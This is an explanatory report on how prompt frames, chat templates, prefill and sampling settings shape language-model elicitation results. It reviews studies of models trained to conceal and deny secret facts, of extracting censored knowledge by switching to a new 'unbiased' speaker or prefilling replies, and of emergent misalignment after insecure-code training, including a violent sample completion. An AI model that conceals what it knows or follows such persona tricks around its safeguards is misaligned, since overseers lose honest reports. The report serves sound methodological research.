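# Raw completion, chat templates and sampling settings in language-model elicitation studies, and whether the results transfer

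## What frames, chat templates and sampling settings are

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Companies sell such models as chat assistants. Developers, governments and outside researchers run elicitation studies to learn what the models can do and how they tend to behave. Elicitation means choosing prompts and settings to bring out an ability, a piece of knowledge or a tendency that a model has. Besides wording the question, researchers choose whether to send it as bare text or inside the markup of a chat, and they choose settings for the software that turns the model's probabilities into a reply. People who use a chat product rarely see these choices, and many studies use combinations that no chat user encounters.

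### How a text predictor becomes a chat model

Language models work on tokens, short strings of characters that are often parts of words. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a guide from Alibaba's language-model team, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization", and puts an English token at three to four characters. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 150,000 for Qwen). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it. A text model's predictions depend only on those earlier tokens and its trained parameters, so anything a researcher wants to convey about the situation has to be in the tokens.

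*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at the AI company Anthropic, describes how developers build an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of books, news articles, code and forum conversations. The result is a base model. It can serve as a crude assistant if someone writes a dialogue and lets the model complete the assistant's part. One early team placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. In post-training, developers use such dialogues to adjust the model's parameters so that the assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. This produces a chat model, which many papers call an instruct model.

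All models of this type continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they have been trained for chat, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly refines one character, "the Assistant", among the many that the base model can already write. They are unsure how complete this account is, but the experimental questions do not depend on it.

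The distinction between base and chat models is not always clear. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose pre-training data already included question-and-answer text, encoded with the same special separator that its chat format later used. A base model's files can also include a chat format. *DUET* (2026) ran Qwen3 base models through the format bundled with them, although Qwen says that its base models have not learned the format. The presence of a chat format in a model's files is therefore little evidence of what the model was trained on.

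### One question in three frames

The frame is the text and markers that surround a prompt's content and indicate what kind of document the model is continuing. The rendered prompt is the exact token sequence the model receives after all formatting. OpenAI's guide to the format of gpt-oss, a family of downloadable models, uses the question "What is 2 + 2?" as its example. The table shows that question in three frames, with the special markers described in words.

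| Frame | Rendered prompt | What it implies about the document and the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Raw completion | The characters "What is 2 + 2?" and nothing more | Some document contains this question. It could be a worksheet, a forum post or a novel. No one in particular speaks next, and the next line may be another question. |
| Plain dialogue | The label "User:", the question, a line break, the label "Assistant:" | The document is a transcript with two parties, and the assistant's words come next. The labels are ordinary text, so the transcript could be a passage quoted in a longer work. |
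| Native chat template (gpt-oss) | A token that opens a message, the role name "user", a token that ends the header, the question, a token that closes the message, the opening token again, the role name "assistant" | The document is a conversation in the format of the model's own chat training. The user has finished, and the assistant's message has begun. |

A chat template is a rule that converts a list of messages into the exact token format used to train the chat model, including special tokens that mark roles. Each special token is a single vocabulary entry. In gpt-oss, for example, the token that opens a message is number 200006. Ordinary prose does not normally contain such tokens, so they are much stronger evidence of a chat than the word "User" followed by a colon.

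How much a frame matters depends on the model's training data. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to six base models and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or only continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often when given bare text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often inside a plain dialogue, which also described the conversation and asked for reasoning before the answer. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question given as bare text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pre-training included questions joined to their answers. If so, a model labelled as a base model may not behave like a naive text predictor, even in a raw completion frame.

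Native templates also differ between models. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five chat models. Four use special markers or bracketed tags, each in its own pattern. The fifth, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, uses just the words "User" and "Assistant" with colons, so its native template is practically the same as a plain dialogue frame. In their instructions to programmers, developers warn against using the wrong template but give no measurements. Hugging Face predicts "drastically worse performance" with the wrong markers, even if they come from another chat model built on the same base model, and OpenAI says that gpt-oss will not work correctly outside its own format.

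An experimenter can also change the frame without fully intending to. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, the manual of a standard program for running benchmarks, describes a single option that turns on the template, removes the space the program otherwise puts between question and answer, and splits any worked examples in the prompt into separate conversation turns. Studies that differ only in whether they use this option therefore differ in at least three ways.

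### What else the rendered prompt can hold

A system prompt is a set of instructions and background information that the model receives before the user's first message. Some templates supply one when the researcher writes none. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an evaluation of two model families, LLaDA and Dream, with the same prompt templates. Dream's template added the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" on its own account, and LLaDA's added nothing. (Both families fill in masked tokens in place of writing strictly from left to right, but they use chat templates like any other chat model.)

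Prefill is text placed at the start of the model's reply, which the model must then continue. It can be as harmless as "The answer is:", but it can also introduce an assumption. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and began its reply with a line of private reasoning about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model completed the line with making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, and they think it very unlikely that the model had learned this goal in training.

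An end-of-turn token marks the end of a message. A chat model learns to produce it when the reply is complete, and the software then stops generating text. Qwen has a separate end-of-document token, which separates texts in pre-training. Bare text has no turns, so a base model continuing it may go past the answer into another question or an unrelated paragraph, and the person scoring the output has to decide where the reply ended.

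In a reasoning mode, the model writes out its working in a marked-off section before the answer. Text in the rendered prompt can also control this. For gpt-oss, a line in the system message sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. For Qwen3, *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) shows that starting the assistant's reply with an empty reasoning block switches reasoning off. This is in effect a prefill, so a researcher who reports "thinking disabled" is describing a change to the prompt.

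### Temperature, top-p and the token budget

Once the prompt is fixed, the model produces a score for every possible next token. The decoding rule is the procedure that gets from those scores to an actual token. Its best-known setting is the temperature T, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). Written out in full:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

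The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates the formula with a toy vocabulary of four tokens that have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. At T = 0.5, the most likely token rises to 87 per cent and the least likely falls to almost zero. At T = 2, the most likely token falls to 45 per cent and the least likely rises to 8. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs usually treat it as a separate instruction to use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

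Top-p samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. The software sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining ones to sum to 1. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced this method as nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). In the toy example with p = 0.9 and T = 1, the top two tokens total only 84 per cent, so the software keeps the third and drops the fourth. If it first lowers the temperature to 0.5, the top two are enough. Because the two settings interact, a study that reports only one does not fully specify the decoding rule. Top-p also makes some replies impossible, however many samples the researcher draws, which temperature does not do at any value above zero.

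The token budget is the largest number of tokens the model may produce in one reply, including hidden reasoning if that counts toward the budget. Generation ends when the model produces a stopping token. If the budget runs out first, the reply is cut off, which researchers call truncation. Budgets vary widely. Liu and colleagues allowed 3,000 tokens in their benchmark tests of mathematical reasoning, while Qwen lists a maximum of 38,912 for a Qwen3 reply with reasoning switched on.

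### What a study measures

An elicitation study measures the distribution of replies given the rendered prompt and the decoding rule. Let r be the rendered prompt and let d stand for the decoding rule, meaning the temperature, top-p, the budget and the stopping tokens taken together. A reply y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on then has the probability

P(y | r, d) = ∏ₜ q(yₜ | r, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; d)

where q is the next-token distribution after the decoding rule has reshaped it. The rate of a behaviour is the sum of P(y | r, d) over all the replies that show it. Researchers estimate that sum by drawing replies and counting. Both r and d stay in the expression to the end, so the frame and the settings are part of the condition under study, in the same way that temperature and pressure are part of the condition when a chemist reports a boiling point.

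Holtzman and colleagues gave an early demonstration that output depends on d, the decoding rule. They had GPT-2 Large continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Searching for the most probable continuation produced the name of a Mexican university over and over, while sampling from the unaltered probabilities, with the same model and prompt, produced incoherent prose about cattle. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a modern chat model is unlikely to show such a crude contrast, but the output of all these models depends on the decoding rule because of how they generate text.

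In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) compare a model's abilities and tendencies to the fragility of a glass, which is a claim about what would happen if something struck it. To measure fragility, one varies the force and records when the glass breaks. To measure a model's disposition, one would vary the relevant features of the context and record how the probability of the behaviour changes. A score under one set of conditions gives a single point on the resulting curve. Their examples of context include deliberation time and available tools, and the frame is another such feature.

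A capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, and a propensity is how often it does something under stated conditions when it could do otherwise. The forum essay *thinking about propensity evaluations* gives the example of GPT-3.5, which usually declined politely to write harmful content but did write it once users had found a way round the refusal. The model had the capability throughout, but its propensity in ordinary use was low. Voudouris and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction, in which a capability varies with the difficulty of the task and a propensity varies with the incentives in the situation. They also reserve the word "elicitation" mainly for attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, uses it for both capabilities and propensities.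 This wider use is more practical because a researcher must choose a frame and a decoding rule in either case.

According to the same chapter, developers should match the context in which they expect people to use the model. For an assistant, that context is the deployed chat setting, meaning the full configuration of template, system prompt, sampling defaults, conversation history, tools and filters that users encounter. Outsiders often cannot inspect it. Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) notes that companies with closed models often apply the template behind the scenes, whether or not the customer wants it.

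Suppose researchers give a base model the opening of a document as bare text, draw 1,000 continuations at temperature 1, and find that 300 of them show some worrying behaviour. This is a good estimate of the rate for that prompt and those sampling settings, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. Drawing 10,000 more continuations would make the estimate more precise, but no closer to the rate in a chat product. The product runs a post-trained version of the model inside a chat template, with a system prompt and different sampling defaults, so its rate could be close to zero or well above 30 per cent. Some findings may still transfer, meaning that they also hold under the new conditions. These might include the rate itself, or only the ranking of several models or the direction in which the rate moves when the researchers change the prompt.

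## Choosing a frame to suit the claim

Those 300 worrying continuations would still be good evidence that the model can produce the behaviour. The choice between bare text and a chat template depends on what the study claims, so a researcher has to settle the claim first. Most elicitation studies claim one of four things: that the weights (the model's trained parameters) can do something, that they hold a piece of knowledge, that training changed a tendency, or that users of a chat product will encounter a behaviour.

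### What each claim asks of the frame

To test a claim about capability, the researcher can use any frame and should look for the one that produces the best performance, which is not always the model's own template. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, found that some chat models did better on certain tasks without a template, so it uses the higher of each model's scores with and without one on every task. *CaLLM* (2026) ran Gemma 3 in its native chat format and in Alpaca, a plain-text layout for instructions. On one benchmark set the average score was 0.31 with Alpaca and 0.21 with the native format, while on another set the two were nearly equal. The researcher has to try several frames to find the best one. Because the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate the model's ability, the researcher should pick the frame on one set of questions and report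 results on another.

Claims about what a model knows allow the same freedom in choosing a frame, provided the information comes from the weights and not from the prompt. A frame that hints at the answer spoils the test, as does scoring that rewards fluent but invented answers. Someone therefore has to check the facts against an independent source.

To support a claim that training changed a tendency, a researcher compares a model before and after the training and tries to keep everything else the same. If the base model gets bare text and the chat model gets its template, any difference between them mixes the effect of training with the effect of the frame. Giving both models the same text avoids this, but that text may be natural input for one and strange for the other. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models refer to themselves, compares base and chat models and also switches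 the template on and off to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the format. A later section covers such crossed designs.

A study that makes a claim about users has to test the model in the deployed chat setting, or as close to it as the researcher can get. Using the native template is only the first part of matching that setting.

### The case for plain text

The strongest practical reason for a raw completion frame is that base and chat models can take exactly the same prompt. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 open models keep track of a character's mistaken belief. Each model received the same passages to complete, so differences in wording could not explain differences in results. Because this may be unfair to the chat models, which learned to answer queries rather than finish passages, the study retested 21 of them with the passages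 rephrased as questions inside their own templates.

Plain text also suits studies that use a model as a measuring instrument. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures the variety in a set of texts by how improbable each one is under a model, given the others. It uses a base model because a chat model may assign unusual probabilities to text that follows or violates its alignment training, and the measure would then reflect whether a text conforms to that training as well as how fluent it is.

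Dropping the template can also remove a chat model's trained assistant manner. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With their templates, the models mostly wrote about rivers and weavers, but without them they also wrote about mirrors, architects and shadows. A researcher who looked only at the chat replies would underestimate the range of what the models can write.

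*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether plain text helps when comparing models from different families. The method gives a model 600 benchmark prompts, turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compresses these lists into one short vector. A classifier then uses the vectors to predict whether two models are related, for instance because one is a fine-tuned version of the other. The researchers tested chat models with and without the chat template, and gave base models plain text throughout. Dropping the template raised accuracy from 91.9 to 93.0 per cent with one way of encoding the replies, from 93.2 to 95.8 with another, and from 93.4 to 94.5 with a third. Wu and colleagues conclude that omitting the template makes the comparison fairer, because every model then works through the same interface.

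The evidence for this is thin. The data consisted of 83 documented pairs of relatives and 83 random pairs. A fifth of these, about 33 pairs, served as the test set, so one more correct prediction adds about three percentage points, more than any of the three gains. Results also varied by about five points between repetitions. All three results are gains, but they come from the same collection of models, so they are not independent confirmations.

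Even a large gain would support only a claim about resemblance between models. In another test, Wu and colleagues replaced the benchmark prompts with lists of random words, such as "disdain chapel intention gymnast", and accuracy was 94.9 per cent. The replies evidently contain enough traces of a model's ancestry to identify its relatives, but they don't represent what the model says to customers. A frame that is excellent for distinguishing models can therefore reveal very little about how any of them behaves in use.

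### Unfamiliar input and uncertain speakers

The main objection to giving a chat model bare text is that its developers did not train it to work that way. *Broken Tokens?* (2025), a study of unusual ways of splitting text into tokens, states that after instruction training, the model's goal is to respond to an instruction rather than continue a given text. Bare text is therefore off the model's training distribution, meaning that it differs from the input the model received in the later stages of training. Solving a problem in an odd frame still shows that the model can solve it, but a failure may be due to the frame.

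The frame also affects whose words the model produces. A chat template assigns the next tokens to the assistant. In bare text, they might come from a narrator, a character in a novel, a forum user or an assistant in a quoted transcript. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly refines one character among many. If so, a researcher who leaves the template may be sampling one of the others.

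Whether that matters depends on the claim. The same weights produce every character, so if a chemist in a made-up story balances a difficult equation, the model can balance it. But if a murderer in the same story describes his next crime, we learn that the model can write murderers, and very little about what the assistant would be willing to do.

Some researchers deliberately have the model speak as someone other than the assistant. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hold a fact, act on it and deny knowing it. One of their methods had the model write the user's side of the conversation, on the premise that the secrecy training applies mainly to the assistant's role. This method and prefill were among their most effective. Writing as the user is a sound way to find out whether a model knows something, but it is a poor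 guide to what the assistant will admit because it deliberately avoids the assistant's role.

### Recovering what censored models know

The models in that experiment had artificial secrets. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied open models from Chinese developers, which were not built for this research. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse, evade or state falsehoods. But they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge and that training suppresses it.

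Most of the work was on Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The researchers generated 960 questions on twelve sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten of these to tune the methods and 90 to test them. To get the correct answers, they asked GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, each question twenty times. They kept the facts that appeared in at least three of the twenty replies and passed a check by another model, which left more than 1,500. Each censored model then answered every question ten times at temperature 1. An automatic scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, flagged refusals, gave the other replies an honesty score from 0 to 100, and recorded which facts each reply included, omitted or contradicted.

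The methods included system prompts that asked for honesty, prefill, earlier examples of truthful answers, further training and direct changes to the model's internal activity. One method dropped the chat template and had the model continue a plain-text transcript. On Qwen3-32B this raised the average honesty score from 42.8 to 62.9 and cut the share of replies containing a falsehood from 36.6 to 16.9 per cent. On the smaller model the score rose from 17.2 to 34.8. The researchers then tried two methods, the transcript and sixteen earlier examples, on three much larger models. The table shows how many of the known facts Casademunt and colleagues recovered from the ten replies combined. They counted a fact as recovered when more replies stated it correctly than contradicted it.

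| Model | Ordinary chat | Plain-text transcript | Chat after sixteen truthful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 27% | 61% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26% | 87% | 92% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 81% | 67% |

These numbers are strong evidence that the models have the knowledge. None of the methods supplied the missing facts. The scorer checked the replies against a fixed list, so a model could not do well just by adopting a critical tone. The gains also appear in five models from three developers.

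These results are much weaker evidence about the chat template itself, because the transcript changed several things at once. It described the first speaker as a censored assistant, showed that assistant evading the question, and then introduced a second speaker described as unbiased. This report classes it as a plain dialogue frame with a new persona. Casademunt and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the new speaker. Each of the three plain-text prompts they tried on the ten tuning questions described the speaker in some way. They did not test the bare question without a persona, or the unbiased speaker inside the native template. Another difference for the three larger models is that their ordinary chat replies were generated with reasoning switched on. Reasoning made little difference to honesty in the Qwen3 models, but the larger models may not behave the same way.

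Other methods in the study raised honesty scores while keeping the chat template. On Qwen3-32B, a prefill that only restated the question raised the score by about 11 points, and a system prompt asking for complete honesty raised it by about 10, compared with 20 for the transcript. Sixteen truthful examples in ordinary chat format did slightly better than the transcript on that model. On the smaller model, the prefill raised the score by 6 points and the system prompt by 3, compared with 18 for the transcript. Knowledge of this kind can therefore be elicited within the chat template, although for some models plain text with a new speaker works far better than asking the model to be honest.

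Sampling several replies also helped. A single ordinary reply from Qwen3-32B contained 45 per cent of the facts on average, but ten replies together contained 69 per cent, more than a single continuation of the transcript. When the researchers asked the model to judge its own earlier replies, presented as another model's work, it sorted truthful from untruthful ones with 86 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. GPT-4.1-mini reached 92 per cent.

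Changing the speaker did not always help. Having the model write the user's next turn inside the chat template had worked well on the models with artificial secrets, but Qwen3-32B scored only 37.9 for honesty this way, lower than in ordinary chat. It usually finished the user's turn and then went on to write the assistant's reply, which was almost always censored.

The transcript had a related difficulty, because its continuations often contained falsehoods that the unbiased speaker offered as examples of what a censored model would say. The larger models also tended to go on to write more example questions and answers. A scorer that treats the whole continuation as one answer can wrongly attribute the quoted falsehoods to the unbiased speaker. Anyone who scores raw continuations therefore has to decide where the answer ends and whose claims to count.

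### Sentence completions for base and chat models alike

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) make the claim about training. They study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o and twelve open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. The effect appeared in GPT-4o. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs.

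Schreiber and Goldstein's main test consists of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times at temperature 1.0, giving 720 completions per model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed the example with ending the friendship. The copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein chose this format so that the same test would work unchanged on base and chat models. They write that base models complete text naturally and that chat models "can complete sentences equally well".

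The paper doesn't specify whether the models received the sentences as raw text or inside a chat template. GPT-4o is a chat product, so its prompts were almost certainly sent as chat messages. A later experiment used various system prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which also implies a chat format, but the format used for the open models in the main tests remains unclear.

Whether the model saw the sentence about betrayal as bare text or inside a chat template would change what the scores mean. As bare text, the sentence has an unknown narrator, and a violent ending might be part of a thriller. Inside a template, it is a message from a user, and the assistant could finish it in the user's voice, speak about itself, or offer sympathy and advice. A judge could rate all of these outputs for alignment, even though they differ in who is speaking and what the speaker is doing.

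Schreiber and Goldstein did not test the premise that chat models complete sentences equally well, and *Broken Tokens?* gives a reason to doubt it. Researchers could easily test it directly by having a second judge record whether each output finishes the sentence, then comparing the share that do for base and chat models in each frame. Liu and colleagues made a similar check when they recorded whether base models answered a question or merely continued it.

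Their results suggest that some models completed the sentences less well than others, and that the problem was not limited to chat models. According to a note to the results, they left completions marked as code out of the alignment scores. The note doesn't say how many, but the reported statistics allow a rough estimate. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the secure and insecure copies differed by 1.34 points, with a p-value of 0.205, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Scores between 0 and 10 cannot have a standard deviation much above 5, so with 720 scores in each group, a gap of 1.34 would be at least five standard errors from zero and the p-value would be tiny. If the test used individual scores, a p-value of 0.205 is possible only if at least one group had roughly 50 scores or fewer left. The same calculation gives a similar limit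 for one run of gpt-oss-20b, a chat model. Most likely, these models had just been trained on code and completed most of the sentences with more code.

*Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the same obstacle. Base models trained on insecure code answered ordinary questions with code every time. When the researchers put the questions in a format that resembled the training data, the base models showed the same misalignment as the chat models. But all the models looked more misaligned in that format than when asked a simple question, so neither format alone gives a neutral comparison.

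Most of these doubts don't affect the comparison between copies of one model trained on secure and insecure code. Both copies presumably received the same prompt in the same frame, so a large gap in their scores shows that the insecure code changed something, at least under those conditions. Comparisons between models are less reliable. Going by their names, four of the twelve open models are base models. Three of those showed the effect in one of two training runs, and the fourth, which had results from only one run, did not. Of the eight chat models, two showed it in both runs and six in neither. That pattern might reflect the stage of training, model size (the two affected chat models are among the largest), an unreported difference in frame, or chance. The paper's finding that larger models are more susceptible pools base and chat models, so it depends on the format working equally well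 for both.

### From claim to frame

| Claim | Frame to use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The weights can do a task | Whichever of several frames gives the best score, with the native template among those tried | Choose the frame on separate questions. Do not infer inability from failure in one frame. |
| The weights hold a piece of knowledge | Any frame that does not supply the answer, including one with a different speaker | Verify the facts independently. Decide which part of the continuation, and which voice, counts as the answer. |
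| Training changed a tendency | The same frame for the model before and after training, repeated in the native template | Report how many outputs from each model were usable answers, and who was speaking in them. |
| Users of a chat product will meet a behaviour | The native template within the full deployed chat setting | Use raw continuations to find behaviours worth testing, and measure their rate in chat. |

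## How the frame changes capability scores

Changing the frame can move a score by tens of percentage points. Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of two base models in different frames. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 38.2 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks when it received only the question, and 0.0 per cent when the same questions came inside a dialogue format that DeepSeek had used for its own model. Two other studies tested chat models and reached opposite conclusions about whether the native template raises or lowers scores. Much of that conflict probably comes from differences in how long the models' replies could be and how the scoring program found their answers.

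### A base model that does best without a template

Liu and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math with four kinds of prompt. The bare prompt contained only the question. The Qwen template used the model family's special tokens and a system message with instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a LaTeX box, a common way of marking the answer for a scoring program. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, is the same plain dialogue frame that Liu and colleagues gave to their six base models. It contains instructions to put the reasoning and the answer in separate tags, and it ends with the opening reasoning tag. The four-shot prompt put four solved problems before the question. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding and limited responses to 3,000 tokens.

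| Prompt | 1.5B, average of five benchmarks | 7B, average of five benchmarks | 7B on AIME 2024 | 7B on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 | 20.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 | 16.7 | 50.6 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 | 3.3 | 61.6 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The original table gives the 7B model's bare-question score on AIME 2024, a hard school competition, as 0.2, which must be a misprint for 20.0. AIME has 30 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points and a score of 0.2 is impossible. The average of 38.2 is also correct only if the score is 20.0.

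Liu and colleagues report that asking the bare question improves scores by about 60 per cent over four-shot prompting, the traditional way to test a base model. The four-shot baseline is slightly unreliable, because its scores on AMC, another school competition, are 20.0 and 22.5, which are possible on 40 questions but not on 83. Most of the other AMC scores in the table are possible on 83 questions but not on 40, so the four-shot scores probably come from a separate evaluation. Without AMC, the 7B model still scores about 50 per cent higher on bare questions than with four examples, so the conclusion holds.

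The ranking of the frames also depends on the benchmark. Four solved examples scored 11 points higher than the Qwen template on MATH500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems, but 13 points lower on AIME, although the AIME gap is only four questions. A frame chosen on one of these benchmarks could therefore be the worse choice on the other.

The model probably scored zero with the R1 template because it failed to write an answer, or wrote one that the scoring program could not read. It solves 69 per cent of MATH500 from bare questions, and a preamble about a user and an assistant would not remove that ability. The smaller model still got 21.2 per cent on MATH500 with the same prompt.

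Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pre-training data included questions joined to their answers, which would explain the strong scores on bare questions. Qwen2.5-Math's developers did include a chat model's question-and-answer pairs. If they joined these as plain text, the model learned to write a solution after a bare question, and a template interferes with that. The Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often inside a dialogue, which is consistent with this explanation. It remains a hypothesis because it depends on how the developers formatted the training data.

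An outsider could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a small open base model on the same question-and-answer pairs, one with the pairs joined as plain text and the other with the pairs inside a template. If the hypothesis is right, each copy should score best in the frame it was trained on. A rival explanation is that the pre-training data included the benchmark questions, and the bare wording helps the model reproduce the answers. A second test should therefore use questions written after the model's training. If the bare prompt keeps its advantage on those questions, the joined format is the better explanation.

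The rival explanation, memory, has some support. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME and 8.7 per cent on the 2025 AIME. The 2025 questions may simply be harder, since a stronger model built on the same base also did worse on them. But that model's score fell by a quarter, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fell by more than half. These measurements did not compare frames, so they show only that memory is a plausible explanation.

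The frame also affects how much later training appears to achieve. Liu and colleagues warn that a template that does not suit the model can destroy its reasoning ability before reinforcement learning rebuilds it. If developers start from the R1 template, with which the model scores zero, much of the improvement they see may be the model recovering what it could already do when given the question alone.

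### Opposite results for chat models

Hochlehnert and colleagues studied models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had learned to reason at length before answering. They compared three prompts: a mathematics instruction inside the native chat template, the question alone inside the template, and the question with no template or instruction. This design separates the effect of the template from the effect of the instruction. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and the researchers averaged scores over ten runs on the two small benchmarks and three on MATH500. Scores were highest with both the instruction and the template, and fell consistently without the template. The text doesn't report how large these differences were, but it recommends always using the native template for instruction-tuned models.

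Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found the reverse. The native template lowered the scores of all six chat models they tested on 200 mathematics questions, as the first two columns of figures show. They ran this comparison to choose a prompt for their attempt to reproduce a claim that language models answer more questions correctly when software skips or repeats some of their internal layers. The text was the same with and without the template. It contained an instruction to give only the final answer in a box, one solved example ("What is 1+1?"), and the real question. The models used greedy decoding and could write at most 50 tokens.

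| Model | Plain text, 200 questions | Same text in one chat message, 200 questions | Plain text, 10,000 questions | Chat with the example as separate turns, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% | 34.8% | 51.4% |
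| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% | 19.2% | 18.8% |

On a 200-question test, a difference of half a point is one question and a difference of two points is four, so the differences for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B could easily be chance. The drops for Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE are far too large to be chance.

The last two columns come from another experiment in the same paper, and they make it hard to attribute the low scores to the template itself. Westerhoff and colleagues again used the native template, but presented the solved example as a real exchange: a user message with the question, an assistant message with the boxed answer, and then a new user message. Llama-3.2-3B now scored almost the same with and without the template. Qwen3-32B scored 51.4 per cent, up from 1 per cent with everything in a single message and much higher than with plain text. The wording of the instruction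 and the program that read the answers also changed, so the new message structure may not account for the whole difference. Even so, Qwen3-32B's score with the same template depended heavily on how the researchers filled it in.

### What separates the three studies

| | Liu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Westerhoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Base models with chat data in pre-training | Models trained to reason at length | Chat models, with reasoning mode off where they had one |
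| Prompt without the template | Bare question | Bare question | Instruction, one solved example and the question |
| Room to reply | 3,000 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 50 tokens |
| Effect of removing the native template | Average rises by 9 to 12 points | Scores fall | Scores rise by 0.5 to 39 points |

Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Liu and colleagues to training stage, since a base model such as Qwen2.5-Math may do well without a template, while instruction-tuned models rely on the format they learned. This is plausible, but it cannot explain the results of Westerhoff and colleagues, whose six models had all been through chat training.

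The limit on reply length is a better candidate explanation there. Fifty tokens is a couple of lines of English, so a chat model that starts by explaining its working will run out of space before it reaches an answer, and the scoring program will mark the reply wrong. Westerhoff and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with different limits, using plain text throughout. Averaged over five levels of difficulty, its score was 35 per cent with 50 tokens, 56 per cent with 512 and 63 per cent with 1,024. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that shorter limits lowered scores. A native template that encourages a model to explain itself could therefore help when there is room for the explanation and hurt when there isn't. Confirming this would require running the same chat models in both frames, with both a short and a long limit, and reading the answers with the same program.

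Solved examples also had different effects in different studies. With the original prompt that Westerhoff and colleagues inherited, which had no example, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.1 per cent and Qwen3-32B scored 0.5 per cent on plain text. Adding the sum 1+1 and its boxed answer raised the scores to 22.6 and 34.8 per cent. This example showed the models where to put the answer and to give it immediately, but taught them no mathematics. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the models had 3,000 tokens and already answered bare questions, scores were lower with four solved examples. Perhaps the models copied the examples' style of solution when their own would have worked better, though the experiment did not test this.

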